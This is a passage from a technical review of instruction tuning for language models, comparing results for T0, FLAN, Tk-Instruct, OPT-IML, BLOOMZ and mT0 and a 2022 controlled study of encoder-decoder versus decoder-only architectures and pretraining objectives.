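| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 11B | 74.3 |

InstructGPT is a GPT-3 model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, partly with human feedback. Tk-Instruct beat it by 10 points with a sixteenth of the parameters. The last row shows an estimated ceiling, which is the score of a T5 trained on up to 1,000 labelled examples of each test task. Tk-Instruct closed 72 per cent of the gap between the untuned T5 and that ceiling.

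The gain of 32 points is large partly because the untuned T5 did hardly better than copying. That T5 had been given additional language-model training, whereas Wang, Mishra and colleagues started Tk-Instruct from a T5 pretrained by span corruption alone, because this gave a better final score. T0 had left open whether instruction tuning needs the added language modelling. Prompt tuning often failed on T5 models without it, but full instruction tuning evidently works.

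### Three rules and an exchange rate

Wang, Mishra and colleagues then found that held-out scores rose log-linearly with the number of training tasks, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Scores also rose log-linearly with model size across five sizes of T5, up to 11 billion parameters. Using more than 64 examples per task did not help, so about 48,000 examples would have been enough for all 757 tasks, although the collection holds up to 6,500 for each. The team varied the number of tasks and examples only on the 3-billion-parameter T5.

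With $T$ tasks and $N$ parameters, the two log-linear rules combine into

$$S \approx a + b\log_2 T + c\log_2 N$$

where $S$ is the held-out score, $b$ the gain from doubling the tasks and $c$ the gain from doubling the model. The formula implies that a team can trade tasks for parameters. T5-Large, with about 770 million parameters, scored 48.0 after tuning on 757 tasks. The 3-billion T5 scored 48.4 after tuning on 128. Six times as many tasks thus made up for having a quarter of the parameters.

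Another score from the same work gives rough values for the slopes. With all 757 tasks the 3-billion model reached 54.3, so

$$b \approx \frac{54.3-48.4}{\log_2(757/128)} \approx 2.3 \qquad c \approx \frac{54.3-48.0}{\log_2(3/0.77)} \approx 3.2$$

Doubling the model's size raised the score about as much as multiplying the number of tasks by 2.6. At that rate, the 3-billion-parameter model would need about 7,700 tasks, nearly five times the entire collection, to match the 11-billion-parameter model's score of 62.0. Each slope was estimated from two points, so these figures show only the order of magnitude.

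### Two decoder-only families

Iyer and colleagues tuned OPT, Meta's openly released family of decoder-only models, to produce OPT-IML. They merged eight collections, including those behind T0, FLAN and Tk-Instruct, into a training set of 1,545 tasks in about 93 categories. To keep test data out of the training set, they searched for long stretches of shared text and inspected about 14,000 pairs of training and test tasks by hand. They chose their recipe on the 30-billion-parameter model, then applied it to the 175-billion-parameter model. Each model was tuned on about 2 billion tokens, 0.6 per cent of the number used to pretrain OPT.

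Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, tuned one model family of each architecture on the same data. The decoder-only family, BLOOM, has 560 million to 176 billion parameters and covers 46 languages. The encoder-decoder family, mT5, is the multilingual version of T5 and has 300 million to 13 billion parameters. The tuning data, xP3, add 30 multilingual datasets to T0's collection and keep the prompts in English. The tuned models are called BLOOMZ and mT0.

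As with T0, the test categories included inference, sentence completion and coreference, none of which were in the tuning data. Sutawika and colleagues scored the models by rank classification and took the median over five randomly chosen prompts. This is a closer comparison than T0 against FLAN because the data, prompts and held-out categories are the same. The pretraining still differs, since BLOOM was trained on 366 billion tokens with causal language modelling and mT5 on a trillion tokens with span corruption.

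### More tasks

The rule about the number of tasks has the best support on decoder-only models. Iyer and colleagues tuned the 30-billion-parameter OPT on nested random samples of 16 to 1,024 tasks, and then on all 1,531 available for that experiment. The next table shows their results at each of their benchmark's three levels of held-out testing, averaged over task categories. The scores are mostly ROUGE-L.

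| Training tasks | Unseen categories, zero-shot | Unseen categories, 5-shot | New tasks in seen categories, zero-shot | New examples of seen tasks, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.4 | 61.3 | 14.9 | 44.0 |
| 64 | 40.0 | 65.3 | 21.1 | 45.1 |
| 256 | 46.1 | 70.5 | 26.9 | 44.4 |
| 1,024 | 53.5 | 72.7 | 37.1 | 44.9 |
| 1,531 | 54.5 | 70.7 | 37.3 | 44.2 |

Up to 1,024 tasks, the zero-shot score on unseen categories rose by 6 to 7 points each time the number of training tasks quadrupled, which is close to log-linear. With five solved examples in the prompt, the score rose by an average of 1.9 points per doubling. The 3-billion-parameter T5 gained 2.3 points per doubling with two examples, on different test tasks. Scores on tasks the model had trained on did not change, so the extra tasks helped only with new ones.

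The model partly learned what form an answer should take. On cause-and-effect questions, going from 16 tasks to 1,531 raised the zero-shot score from 17 to 62, but the five-shot score only from 50 to 60. Solved examples in the prompt already show the model what an answer looks like. Across all four unseen categories, the gain was 20 points without examples and 9 with them, so roughly half of the zero-shot gain may come from learning the form of the answer.

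The last increase, from 1,024 to 1,531 tasks, raised zero-shot scores by one point and lowered five-shot scores by two. That may be the start of a plateau or just noise, since Iyer and colleagues drew one sample of tasks per size and scored at most 250 prompts per test task.

They also varied the number of task categories, since adding categories had steadily improved FLAN. Going from 4 categories to 93 raised the zero-shot average over all levels from 42.2 to 44.7, while the five-shot average fell from 56.9 to 56.0. On unseen categories, grammar correction improved by 20 points and word analogy fell by 19. The four largest categories already contained 673 tasks, so even the model trained on the fewest categories saw a wide variety of tasks. FLAN's experiment started with a single category, but the OPT experiment did not include models trained on fewer than four.

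Other changes to the data had mixed effects on OPT:

- Adding 1 per cent of data with written-out reasoning raised the average score on two unseen reasoning datasets from 12 to 32.
- Mixing in 5 per cent of ordinary pretraining text raised the five-shot average from 57.6 to 59.4 and lowered the zero-shot average by half a point.
- Half a per cent of dialogue data cost about one point in zero-shot tests, mainly because the model became worse at keeping to a required answer format.

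Iyer and colleagues ran none of these variations on an encoder-decoder model.

### Examples per task

Neither project tested whether 64 examples per task are enough for a decoder-only model. In a similar-looking OPT experiment, Iyer and colleagues varied how heavily each dataset counted in the training mixture. They weighted datasets by size, but capped the size used for weighting to keep large datasets from dominating. They tried caps from 128 to 16,384 examples, as well as no effective cap. A cap of 128 worked about as well as one of 4,096, and every cap gave a better average than no effective cap.

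The cap limits how often training draws on a dataset but leaves all its examples available, so a dataset of 100,000 examples capped at 128 still provides a new example at almost every draw. The result therefore concerns the balance between large and small datasets. Testing the T5 rule would require cutting each dataset to 64 fixed examples and changing nothing else.

How many added tasks would make up for having fewer parameters is also untested on OPT, because Iyer and colleagues varied the number of tasks at only one model size.

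### Larger models

Larger decoder-only models also scored higher after tuning, though how much of the gain came from tuning depends on the prompt. Iyer and colleagues tested OPT on 14 standard datasets that were not in the tuning data, comparing its scores before and after tuning. They used GPT-3's prompts and also included a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

| Parameters | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, 32-shot | Tuned, 32-shot |
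|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 54.4 | 56.9 | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| 30B | 59.2 | 66.3 | 60.5 | 64.4 |
| 175B | 61.4 | 68.2 | 69.9 | 70.3 |

Three sizes are too few to establish a log-linear curve. The tuned zero-shot score rose by about 2.1 points per doubling from 1.3 to 30 billion parameters and by 0.7 from 30 to 175 billion. The tuned 32-shot score rose by 2.3 points per doubling in both ranges.

With 32 solved examples in the prompt, tuning added almost nothing at 175 billion parameters. The 4-point gain at 30 billion comes from one small inference dataset, CB, on which the base model scored 6 per cent, far below chance, and the tuned model scored 79. Without CB, tuning lowers the average by about one point. The zero-shot gain at 30 billion depends less on CB, shrinking from 7 points to 3.5 without it.

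On StoryCloze, the measured gain from instruction tuning depends heavily on the prompt. With GPT-3's prompt, the 175-billion-parameter OPT went from 82.9 before tuning to 83.3 after it, a gain of 0.4 points. With the prompts written for T0, it went from 57.0 to 95.0, a gain of 38 points. Using the better prompt for each model gives a gain of 12 points, which is the fairest of the three figures. Iyer and colleagues note that GPT-3's prompts had been refined for performance, while the T0 and FLAN collections include poor ones, so a tuned model's gain on those collections includes its better handling of bad wording.

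FLAN's team had found that instruction tuning made their models worse at 8 billion parameters and below. Iyer and colleagues saw gains of more than 20 points on FLAN's own tests at both 30 and 175 billion, and concluded that their models did not show the same emergent pattern. Both sizes are above the range where FLAN's models got worse, although 30 billion falls between 8 and 68 billion, where FLAN's team tested no models. The 1.3-billion OPT is more relevant. It gained 2.5 points in zero-shot tests, all from CB and RTE, while its average on the other 12 datasets barely changed. So a small decoder-only model can be instruction-tuned without the general loss that FLAN's small models suffered, even when it is compared with a base model given GPT-3's prompts.

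The table compares BLOOMZ and mT0 size by size, using the percentage of correct answers on the English part of XWinograd, a coreference test with two choices per question. It has no column for untuned mT5 because that model cannot do such tests.

| Parameters, BLOOM / mT5 | BLOOM, untuned | BLOOMZ | mT0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560M / 580M | 50.6 | 50.2 | 51.0 |
| 1.1B / 1.2B | 51.1 | 50.2 | 52.3 |
| 1.7B / none | 50.7 | 52.1 | – |
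| 3B / 3.7B | 51.0 | 54.8 | 57.9 |
| 7.1B / none | 50.2 | 60.1 | – |
| none / 13B | – | – | 79.9 |
| 176B / none | 50.3 | 67.9 | – |

Both tuned families score at chance at their smallest sizes and rise above it somewhere between 1 and 4 billion parameters. At similar sizes the encoder-decoder is ahead by 1 to 3 points, and its scores then rise much faster with size. The amount of tuning also varied, because Sutawika and colleagues stopped each run where validation scores were best. The 1.1-billion BLOOMZ was tuned on only 0.5 billion tokens, compared with 8.4 billion for the next size up, which may be why it shows no gain.

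Small models did better on other tests. On RTE, the smallest BLOOMZ scored 64 per cent, while the untuned 176-billion-parameter BLOOM performed at chance. Sutawika and colleagues conclude that tuning helps even at 560 million parameters and that the gap between tuned and untuned models widens with size.

The widening mostly reflects the tuned models' scores rather than the gain from tuning in general, because untuned BLOOM stayed near guessing at every size. Sutawika and colleagues attribute this to zero-shot testing with prompts not adapted to the model. With GPT-3's prompt, the untuned 1.3-billion-parameter OPT scored 73 per cent on Winograd, a very similar test, which is higher than the largest BLOOMZ scored after tuning. A better prompt would probably have raised untuned BLOOM's scores too, most of all at the largest sizes.

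On coding, the gap moved in the opposite direction. HumanEval tests whether a model can complete short Python functions, and the table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Parameters | BLOOM | BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|
| 560M | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 1.1B | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 1.7B | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 3B | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| 7.1B | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| 176B | 15.5 | 12.1 |

Tuning more than doubled the smallest model's HumanEval score and cut the largest model's by more than a fifth. Most answers in xP3 are a single sentence or less, and tuning on them shortened the average solution from 247 characters for BLOOM to 144 for BLOOMZ. xP3 contains other programming tasks, so HumanEval is not a strict held-out test for BLOOMZ. When Sutawika and colleagues tuned the 176-billion-parameter model on T0's data, which contain no code, its score fell to 6.1.

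BLOOMZ also stopped too early on long translations. The 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 0 BLEU on multi-sentence legal texts, and 9 when the team forced it to write at least 768 tokens. The rule that larger models gain more from tuning therefore depends on test answers being about as short as those in the tuning data.

### The same recipe on both architectures

BLOOMZ and mT0 share their tuning data, so changing it can show whether the better recipe for one family is also better for the other. Sutawika and colleagues tried two changes.

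xP3 replaced T0's English collection with more tasks, more prompts and many more languages. Only 39 per cent of xP3 is English, yet both the 176-billion-parameter decoder BLOOMZ and the 13-billion-parameter encoder-decoder mT0 did better on English test tasks after training on it. The improvement in both architectures fits the rule that more tasks help, although xP3 also changes the languages and the prompts.

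The other change was to machine-translate many of the tuning prompts into the language of each dataset. On XNLI, a multilingual inference test, this helped both models when the test prompts were human translations. BLOOMZ rose from 40.4 to 43.9 per cent and mT0 from 45.0 to 46.9. With English test prompts, BLOOMZ fell from 53.0 to 49.0 while mT0 rose from 48.2 to 51.3, so testing only mT0 would have missed the drop in BLOOMZ. The two models also differ in size and pretraining, so the difference may not be due to architecture.

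### Home advantage

Iyer and colleagues tested OPT-IML against T0, FLAN and Tk-Instruct on the tests built for each of those models. The T0 and FLAN comparisons use 12 and 15 datasets and mostly measure accuracy. The Tk-Instruct comparison uses 44 tasks from three held-out categories and measures ROUGE-L.

| Tests | Solved examples in prompt | Original model | OPT-IML, 30B | OPT-IML, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
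| T0's (11B) | 0 | 53.8 | 48.3 | 53.2 |
| T0's (11B) | 5 | 47.8 | 50.1 | 55.6 |
| FLAN's (137B) | 0 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| FLAN's (137B) | 5 for OPT-IML, varying by dataset for FLAN | 64.9 | 58.3 | 65.6 |
| Tk-Instruct's (11B) | 0 | 46.1 | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| Tk-Instruct's (11B) | 2 | 65.3 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Tk-Instruct's (11B) | 5 | 58.4 | 46.9 | 53.0 |

The larger OPT-IML model did slightly better than FLAN, but OPT-IML's training data included some of FLAN's test categories. It needed sixteen times as many parameters as T0 to match T0's zero-shot results. Tk-Instruct beat the larger OPT-IML by 12 points when prompts included two solved examples, the format Tk-Instruct was trained on, but lost by 5 points without examples.

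The encoder-decoder models depended heavily on familiar prompts. T0 had never trained on prompts containing solved examples, and adding five of them lowered its score on RTE from 80 per cent to 47, which is worse than guessing. OPT-IML had trained on only a few such prompts, all in its reasoning data, yet adding five examples raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score from 73 to 83. Iyer and colleagues interpreted this as an advantage of decoder-only models in few-shot use. But OPT-IML had trained on many prompt formats and T0 on only one style, so the comparison doesn't show that architecture caused the difference.

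Two encoder-decoder models can also do poorly on each other's prompts. T0 scored only 2 points above the untuned T5 on Tk-Instruct's tests, and Wang, Mishra and colleagues suspected that the unfamiliar style of instruction was the cause. Sutawika and colleagues found that a multilingual Tk-Instruct did much worse than an mT0 of the same size on prompts in T0's style. The models in each pair share an architecture, so the tuning data must account for most of the gap between them.

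OPT shows the same sensitivity. FLAN's templates made up 5 per cent of the original training mixture. When Iyer and colleagues raised that share to between 20 and 35 per cent, accuracy on the held-out dataset COPA, in FLAN's format, rose from 79 per cent to between 81 and 91, with most of the mixtures gaining at least six points. None of the mixtures included tasks from COPA's category. A held-out score can therefore improve because the prompt resembles those used in training, even when the task is new.

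### Small encoder-decoders ahead of large decoders

The 13-billion-parameter mT0 beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOMZ on average, though not on every test. The scores below are percentages of correct answers with English prompts, averaged over languages.

| Test | Guessing | BLOOMZ, 176B | mT0, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (inference) | 33.3 | 53.0 | 48.2 |
| XCOPA (sentence completion) | 50.0 | 72.5 | 81.4 |
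| XStoryCloze (sentence completion) | 50.0 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| XWinograd (coreference) | 50.0 | 60.1 | 70.5 |

Sutawika and colleagues attribute mT0's lead to its architecture together with span corruption, and to its longer pretraining. mT5 saw almost three times as many tokens as BLOOM. Total computation cannot be the reason, because BLOOM used far more of it. By the usual estimates the two pretraining runs took

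$$6 \times (176\times10^{9}) \times (366\times10^{9}) \approx 3.9\times10^{23} \quad\text{and}\quad 3 \times (13\times10^{9}) \times 10^{12} = 3.9\times10^{22}$$

operations, a tenfold difference in BLOOM's favour.

OPT-IML trailed a smaller encoder-decoder in much the same way on two hard tests, MMLU and Big-Bench Hard (BBH). MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and BBH collects difficult tasks from BIG-bench. Iyer and colleagues tuned OPT on all 1,991 of their tasks for this comparison. A team at Google had tuned T5 and PaLM, a large decoder-only family, on a similar number.

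| Base model | Architecture | BBH, before and after tuning | MMLU 5-shot, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30B | Decoder-only | 28.4 → 30.9 | 26.1 → 43.2 |
| OPT, 175B | Decoder-only | 30.2 → 35.7 | 34.2 → 47.1 |
| T5, 11B | Encoder-decoder | 29.5 → 45.3 | 25.9 → 54.9 |
| PaLM, 62B | Decoder-only | 37.4 → 47.5 | 55.1 → 59.6 |
| PaLM, 540B | Decoder-only | 49.1 → 57.9 | 71.3 → 73.5 |

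Iyer and colleagues offer several explanations. OPT's pretraining data contained 180 billion unique tokens, while T5 was trained on a trillion tokens and PaLM on about 800 billion, and the composition of the data also differed. They cite PaLM's developers, who found that encoder-decoders fine-tune more effectively than decoder-only models of similar size. Their recipe also omitted a form of training with solved examples that added 2 to 3 points on both tests.

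The PaLM rows suggest that OPT's weakness comes mainly from its pretraining. The untuned 62-billion PaLM outscored the tuned 175-billion OPT on both tests, and both are decoder-only. The comparison with T5 is harder to explain this way, because the 11-billion T5 and the 30-billion OPT started from nearly the same scores, close to guessing on MMLU, and tuning added 29 points to T5 and 17 to OPT. T5 may have learned more in pretraining than its base scores showed, or its architecture may have made the tuning more effective.

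Bidirectional attention over the input, a feature of encoder-decoder models, is easy to add to a decoder-only model. Sutawika and colleagues used it while tuning BLOOM and found no improvement over the ordinary causal mask, although they knew of other work in which it had helped. If bidirectional attention was behind mT0's lead, adding it only during instruction tuning was not enough to close the gap.

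## 2022: the first controlled comparison of architectures

The mT0 and BLOOMZ families differ in architecture, pretraining objective and length of pretraining, so we cannot tell from their scores which of these put mT0 ahead. Earlier in 2022, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that varied architecture and objective separately. They belonged to BigScience, the research collaboration that built BLOOM, and wanted to find the best design for that model. They pretrained six models on the same text, tuned all six on T0's data and compared their scores before and after tuning.

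### Six models

The study covers three architectures: the encoder-decoder, the ordinary decoder-only model, and the decoder-only model with bidirectional input attention. Wang and colleagues pretrained one model of each kind by span corruption and another by language modelling. They used causal language modelling for the ordinary decoder-only model. For the other two they used prefix language modelling, because input tokens in those models can attend to later ones, so causal language modelling would expose the words the model had to predict.

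Every model processed 168 billion tokens of C4, the web text that T5 learned from. The decoder-only models have 24 layers and 4.8 billion parameters. The encoder-decoders have 24 layers on each side and 11 billion parameters. By the usual estimates, pretraining took

$$6 \times (4.8\times10^{9}) \times (168\times10^{9}) \approx 4.8\times10^{21} \quad\text{and}\quad 3 \times (11\times10^{9}) \times (168\times10^{9}) \approx 5.5\times10^{21}$$

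operations, so the comparison is close to compute-matched but far from parameter-matched.

Wang and colleagues then tuned the models on 13 billion tokens of T0's training mixture, at T0's learning rate. They left out the extra language modelling that T0's base model had received, because it showed no consistent benefit in a trial on models pretrained on 42 billion tokens. Using language modelling for the last 4 billion of the 42 billion pretraining tokens changed the tuned encoder-decoder's score from 53.7 to 52.6 on one test suite and from 45.4 to 45.7 on the other.

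The first suite consists of T0's 11 held-out datasets, scored by the median over several prompts. The second comes from EleutherAI, a research group that maintains a widely used testing program. It has about 30 datasets, each with one prompt modelled on GPT-3's. Only the T0 suite is a strict held-out test, because the tuning data include three of the EleutherAI datasets and also cover multiple-choice question answering, which ten more of them test.

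### Tuning reverses the ranking

The table gives average scores before and after tuning. Wang and colleagues did not test the fully pretrained span-corruption models before tuning, because halfway through pretraining those models scored only 35 to 38 on the EleutherAI suite, where guessing gives 33.

| Architecture | Pretraining objective | EleutherAI suite, before → after | T0 suite, before → after |
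|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | Causal language modelling | 44.2 → 50.4 | 42.4 → 51.4 |
| Decoder-only, bidirectional input attention | Prefix language modelling | 43.5 → 48.9 | 41.8 → 54.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | Prefix language modelling | 39.9 → 44.2 | 41.7 → 45.8 |
| Decoder-only | Span corruption | – → 47.1 | – → 50.3 |
| Decoder-only, bidirectional input attention | Span corruption | – → 51.0 | – → 55.2 |
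| Encoder-decoder | Span corruption | – → 51.3 | – → 60.6 |
| Guessing | | 32.9 | 41.7 |

Before tuning, the ordinary decoder-only model scores highest on the EleutherAI suite, and all three tested models score at or near chance on the T0 suite. After tuning, the encoder-decoder pretrained by span corruption scores highest on both suites. It beats the ordinary decoder-only model by 9.2 points on the T0 suite but only 0.9 points on the EleutherAI suite.

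These results also support the view, in the dispute of 2021, that FLAN's tuning recipe caused the decline of its small models, rather than their size or architecture. Tuning had lowered the held-out scores of FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model. In the 2022 comparison, a smaller decoder-only model, also pretrained by causal language modelling, gained 9 points on held-out tasks. It gained 6 on the EleutherAI suite, where GPT-3's prompts helped the base model, although some of that gain comes from tasks similar to the tuning data. Its tuning run was about fifty times as long as FLAN's and used a much higher learning rate.

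When Wang and colleagues tuned the models from halfway through pretraining, at 84 billion tokens, three of them tied at 49.0 on the EleutherAI suite. Before tuning, the ordinary decoder-only model had scored 42.4, the span-corruption model with bidirectional input attention 37.7, and the span-corruption encoder-decoder 34.6. The encoder-decoder therefore gained more than twice as much as the ordinary decoder-only model.

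### The objective matters as much as the architecture

The encoder-decoder pretrained with prefix language modelling has the lowest tuned score on both suites. It scores 45.8 on the T0 suite, 5.6 points below the ordinary decoder-only model pretrained with causal language modelling, even though it has more than twice as many parameters. An encoder-decoder architecture is therefore not an advantage in itself.

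Replacing the language modelling objective with span corruption raises the encoder-decoder's T0-suite score by 14.8 points. The same change raises the score of the decoder-only model with bidirectional attention over its input by 1.2 points and lowers the ordinary decoder-only model's by 1.1. The effect of the objective depends on the architecture, so neither can be ranked without specifying the other.

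Prefix language modelling computes a loss on only half of the tokens, but this probably does not explain the encoder-decoder's poor result. After 84 billion tokens, the causal model had computed a loss on as many tokens as the prefix models had by the end. When tuned from there, it scored 49.9 on the T0 suite and 49.0 on the other, still well ahead of the prefix-trained encoder-decoder. The best model was also trained with span corruption, which computed a loss on even fewer tokens, about 30 billion.

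Wang and colleagues do not explain why prefix language modelling suits the encoder-decoder so badly. The decoder may learn to make little use of the encoder because it can continue a text fairly well from the last few words it has produced. To fill a gap, however, it needs the text on both sides, which only the encoder can supply. The study did not test this explanation, and experiments from 2025 conflict with the poor result for prefix pretraining.

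Comparing the three models pretrained by span corruption lets us separate the effect of the attention mask from the effect of adding an encoder. Letting the decoder-only model attend to the input in both directions adds 4.9 points on the T0 suite, and moving to an encoder-decoder adds another 5.4. On the EleutherAI suite, the same changes add 3.9 and 0.3 points, so nearly all of the architectural advantage there comes from the mask change, which adds no parameters.

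Research on translation from the same year is consistent with this. In *Examining Scaling and Transfer of Language Model Architectures for Machine Translation*, Zhang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared encoder-decoders with single-stack models across model sizes and amounts of data. They found that single-stack models could match encoder-decoders on supervised translation if all the words of the source sentence could attend to one another. They trained the models for translation, so the result is not evidence about unseen tasks.

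### Why the gap depends on the test suite

Ten of the 11 T0 datasets also appear in the EleutherAI suite, with different prompts. The gap is much smaller on the EleutherAI suite, which could be because of the prompts or the additional datasets.

On each shared dataset, every model scored higher with the EleutherAI prompt than with the average T0 prompt, and about as high as with the best T0 prompt. The difference from the average was largest for decoder-only models before tuning, the setting for which GPT-3's developers had refined the EleutherAI prompts.

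To separate the two causes, Wang and colleagues used the EleutherAI prompts throughout and split the datasets into those shared with T0's suite and the rest. The encoder-decoders still did better on the shared datasets. On the rest, the ordinary decoder-only model did far better. The choice of datasets therefore explains more of the disagreement than the wording of the prompts does.

Much of the decoder-only model's improvement on the other datasets came from LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage. This is almost exactly what causal language modelling trains a model to do. Averaged over 30 datasets, a 30-point lead on one adds one point to the overall lead, slightly more than the encoder-decoder's whole lead on the EleutherAI suite.

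The T0 suite may instead favor models with bidirectional input attention. Five of its 11 datasets test inference and a sixth involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so more than half require comparing two pieces of text. Bidirectional attention should help with such comparisons, as in the pigeon example. This would fit the results, but the study did not test it.

On a broader set of tasks, the best encoder-decoder and the ordinary decoder-only model performed nearly equally well after tuning, so a team choosing a model could reasonably treat the 9-point gap as specific to tasks like T0's.

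### Converting one design into another

The best model for generating text and the best model for instruction tuning had different designs. Pretraining both from scratch would double the compute, so Wang and colleagues tried converting one into the other.

They first took the span-corruption model with bidirectional input attention, gave it a causal mask and continued training with causal language modelling. It needed another 105 billion tokens to match the loss of a model trained from scratch on 168 billion. They then did the reverse, removing the causal mask over the input of the ordinary decoder-only model and continuing with span corruption. This took only 51 billion more tokens to match the span-corruption loss of a model trained from scratch on 168 billion. A team could therefore train both models with about 1.3 times the compute needed for one.

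Wang and colleagues tried to convert an encoder-decoder into a decoder-only model by giving the encoder an empty input and training the decoder on causal language modelling. The loss remained worse than that of a model trained from scratch, and they stopped the run early. At least by this method, the decoder of a T5-style model is a poor starting point for a decoder-only model.

To see whether conversion improves instruction tuning, the study compared three models, each pretrained on a total of 219 billion tokens. All three began with causal language modelling under a causal mask.

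| Last 51 billion tokens of pretraining | Mask over the input during tuning | EleutherAI suite | T0 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal language modelling | Causal | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| Causal language modelling | Open | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| Span corruption with an open mask | Open | 52.3 | 54.9 |

Allowing bidirectional attention over the input only during tuning made essentially no difference to the T0-suite score, which went from 52.1 to 52.0. Sutawika and colleagues later found a similar lack of effect with BLOOM. Adding a stage of span-corruption training raised the score to 54.9, close to the 55.2 of the model that had used span corruption from the start. This closed about a third of the gap to the encoder-decoder, which scored 60.6 despite having processed 51 billion fewer tokens.

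Wang and colleagues describe the converted model as the best of the three by a significant margin, but their full results support this only on the T0 suite. On the EleutherAI suite, the converted model and the model that was changed only by using a new mask during tuning both score 52.3.

The conversion also changes both the objective and how long the model trains with an open mask. A model pretrained by prefix language modelling, with an open mask but no span corruption, reached 54.0 on the T0 suite after fewer tokens. The benefit of conversion may therefore come largely from training with an open mask. A fourth model, with 51 billion tokens of prefix language modelling in the last stage, would have tested this.

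Changing the mask during tuning alone did produce a gain in a later experiment. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (*Bitune*, 2024) tuned decoder-only models on about 10,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4, adjusting a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. With an open mask over the prompt, the average score on five multiple-choice tests rose for two openly released models, from 70.4 to 71.9 for Llama 3 8B and from 45.7 to 47.9 for Gemma 2B. These gains are averages over three runs, and the learning rate had been chosen for the causal version.

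The result from Kopiczko and colleagues differs less from the 2022 result than it appears to. They used one prompt per test and included general question answering, so their tests resemble the EleutherAI suite more than the T0 suite. On the EleutherAI suite, Wang and colleagues also saw a gain of one point from the mask alone. Changing the mask during tuning may improve scores slightly on such tests, but by much less than the encoder-decoder's lead on the T0 suite.

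Tay, Wei and colleagues at Google tried a related conversion on much larger models in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022). They continued training PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, letting each input token attend to the whole input. Half of the training examples used prefix language modelling and half used span corruption, sometimes with longer gaps or more text removed. After 1.3 billion further tokens, which took 0.16 per cent more computation, the largest model beat the original on 21 of 26 language tasks, tested with one solved example or none.

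Tay and colleagues also fine-tuned the two smaller models on SuperGLUE. Conversion raised the average score from 83.4 to 86.1 at 8 billion parameters and from 89.5 to 91.4 at 62 billion. The original 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored lower than a T5 with less than a tenth as many parameters, which fits the idea that causal pretraining leaves a decoder-only model weaker for fine-tuning. These results show that conversion can work far above 5 billion parameters. But the experiments did not include instruction tuning followed by a held-out test, so they cannot show whether the gain of nearly three points on the T0 suite would persist.

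### From 5 billion parameters to larger models

Wang and colleagues tested only one model size per architecture, so their study cannot show whether a gap between architectures grows or shrinks with size. They argue that the scale of their experiments makes the conclusions more likely to hold for larger models, and their models were far larger than those in the T5 paper's comparison. Other evidence on the effect of size is mixed. mT0's lead over BLOOMZ on English coreference questions widened with size, but PaLM gained less on SuperGLUE from conversion at 62 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

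The amount of pretraining was also small, a fraction of what T5 and PaLM had received, and developers of later open models used several trillion tokens. The best model's rank was stable during the study, since the span-corruption encoder-decoder already scored 56.5 on the T0 suite after 84 billion tokens, higher than any other model after 168 billion. Its later progress was slow, however. T0, with the same architecture and objective and about eight times as much pretraining, scored 62.5, only 1.9 points more than the encoder-decoder at the end of the study.

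Doubling the ordinary decoder-only model's pretraining from 84 to 168 billion tokens raised its score after tuning by 1.5 points on the T0 suite and 1.4 on the EleutherAI suite. Matching the 1.4 trillion tokens used for T0, the encoder-decoder, would take about three more doublings. If each brought the same gain, the decoder-only model would score about 56 on the T0 suite and 55 on the EleutherAI suite, against 62.5 and 52.2 for T0. Two data points are weak support for a forecast, but they show that T0's small lead on the EleutherAI suite could easily reverse if the decoder-only model were pretrained for longer.

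Wang and colleagues did not train an 11-billion-parameter decoder-only model, so the 5.4-point gap between the two best models on the T0 suite could come from the encoder-decoder's extra parameters or from its split into an encoder and a decoder. The T5 paper's results for an encoder-decoder with shared parameters suggest that parameter count is not the whole explanation, though that model was far smaller. Wang and colleagues' study therefore doesn't directly show which architecture is better when memory is limited.

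In most of the tests, a model chooses among given answers. All 11 datasets in the T0 suite work this way, and none requires a long answer. Wang and colleagues warn that a tuned encoder-decoder may be unsuitable for many open-ended writing tasks. The LAMBADA results suggest that a suite with more free generation would favour decoder-only models, and people now use language models largely for such generation.

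The tuning recipe might have favoured the encoder-decoder as well, because it came from T0. Wang and colleagues tested one part of it, dropout, which randomly switches off a fraction of the network's units during training. Dropout improved held-out scores by a similar proportion in all six models. This is one of the few pieces of direct evidence that a recipe choice carries over between architectures. Wang and colleagues did not try other learning rates.

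T0's prompts were another possible source of bias. Sutawika and colleagues point out that the contributors had encoder-decoders in mind and often put no clear break between the question and the answer. An encoder-decoder has that break built in. But when Sutawika and colleagues rewrote many of the prompts for BLOOM, the results were not significantly better than when they just inserted a space, so the missing break probably explains little of the gap.

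For a decoder-only model of 7 billion parameters or more, the study gives good reason to expect that tuning on a T0-style mixture will help with unseen tasks. It also suggests that an encoder-decoder pretrained at the same cost would do better on T0's kind of task, and that some span corruption before tuning would recover part of the difference. These predictions extrapolate over more than size. Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion pretraining tokens:

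$$\frac{6 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (2\times10^{12})}{6 \times (4.8\times10^{9}) \times (168\times10^{9})} \approx 17$$

It would have about 17 times the pretraining computation of the study's decoder-only models, almost entirely because it would be trained on more text. It is uncertain how well the recommended conversion works after that much causal pretraining. Tay and colleagues found that the conversion's benefit for the 8-billion-parameter PaLM was largest around the middle of pretraining and shrank as the model's performance levelled off.

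BigScience had to extrapolate much further, to 176 billion parameters, and chose the ordinary decoder-only design. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the finished model, justifies this choice on the grounds that the decoder-only model performed best before tuning and could be converted later. All the leading models above 100 billion parameters also had that design at the time. But Sutawika and colleagues made BLOOMZ by tuning BLOOM directly, without the span-corruption stage that the study had recommended, so BLOOMZ was not a test of that advice.

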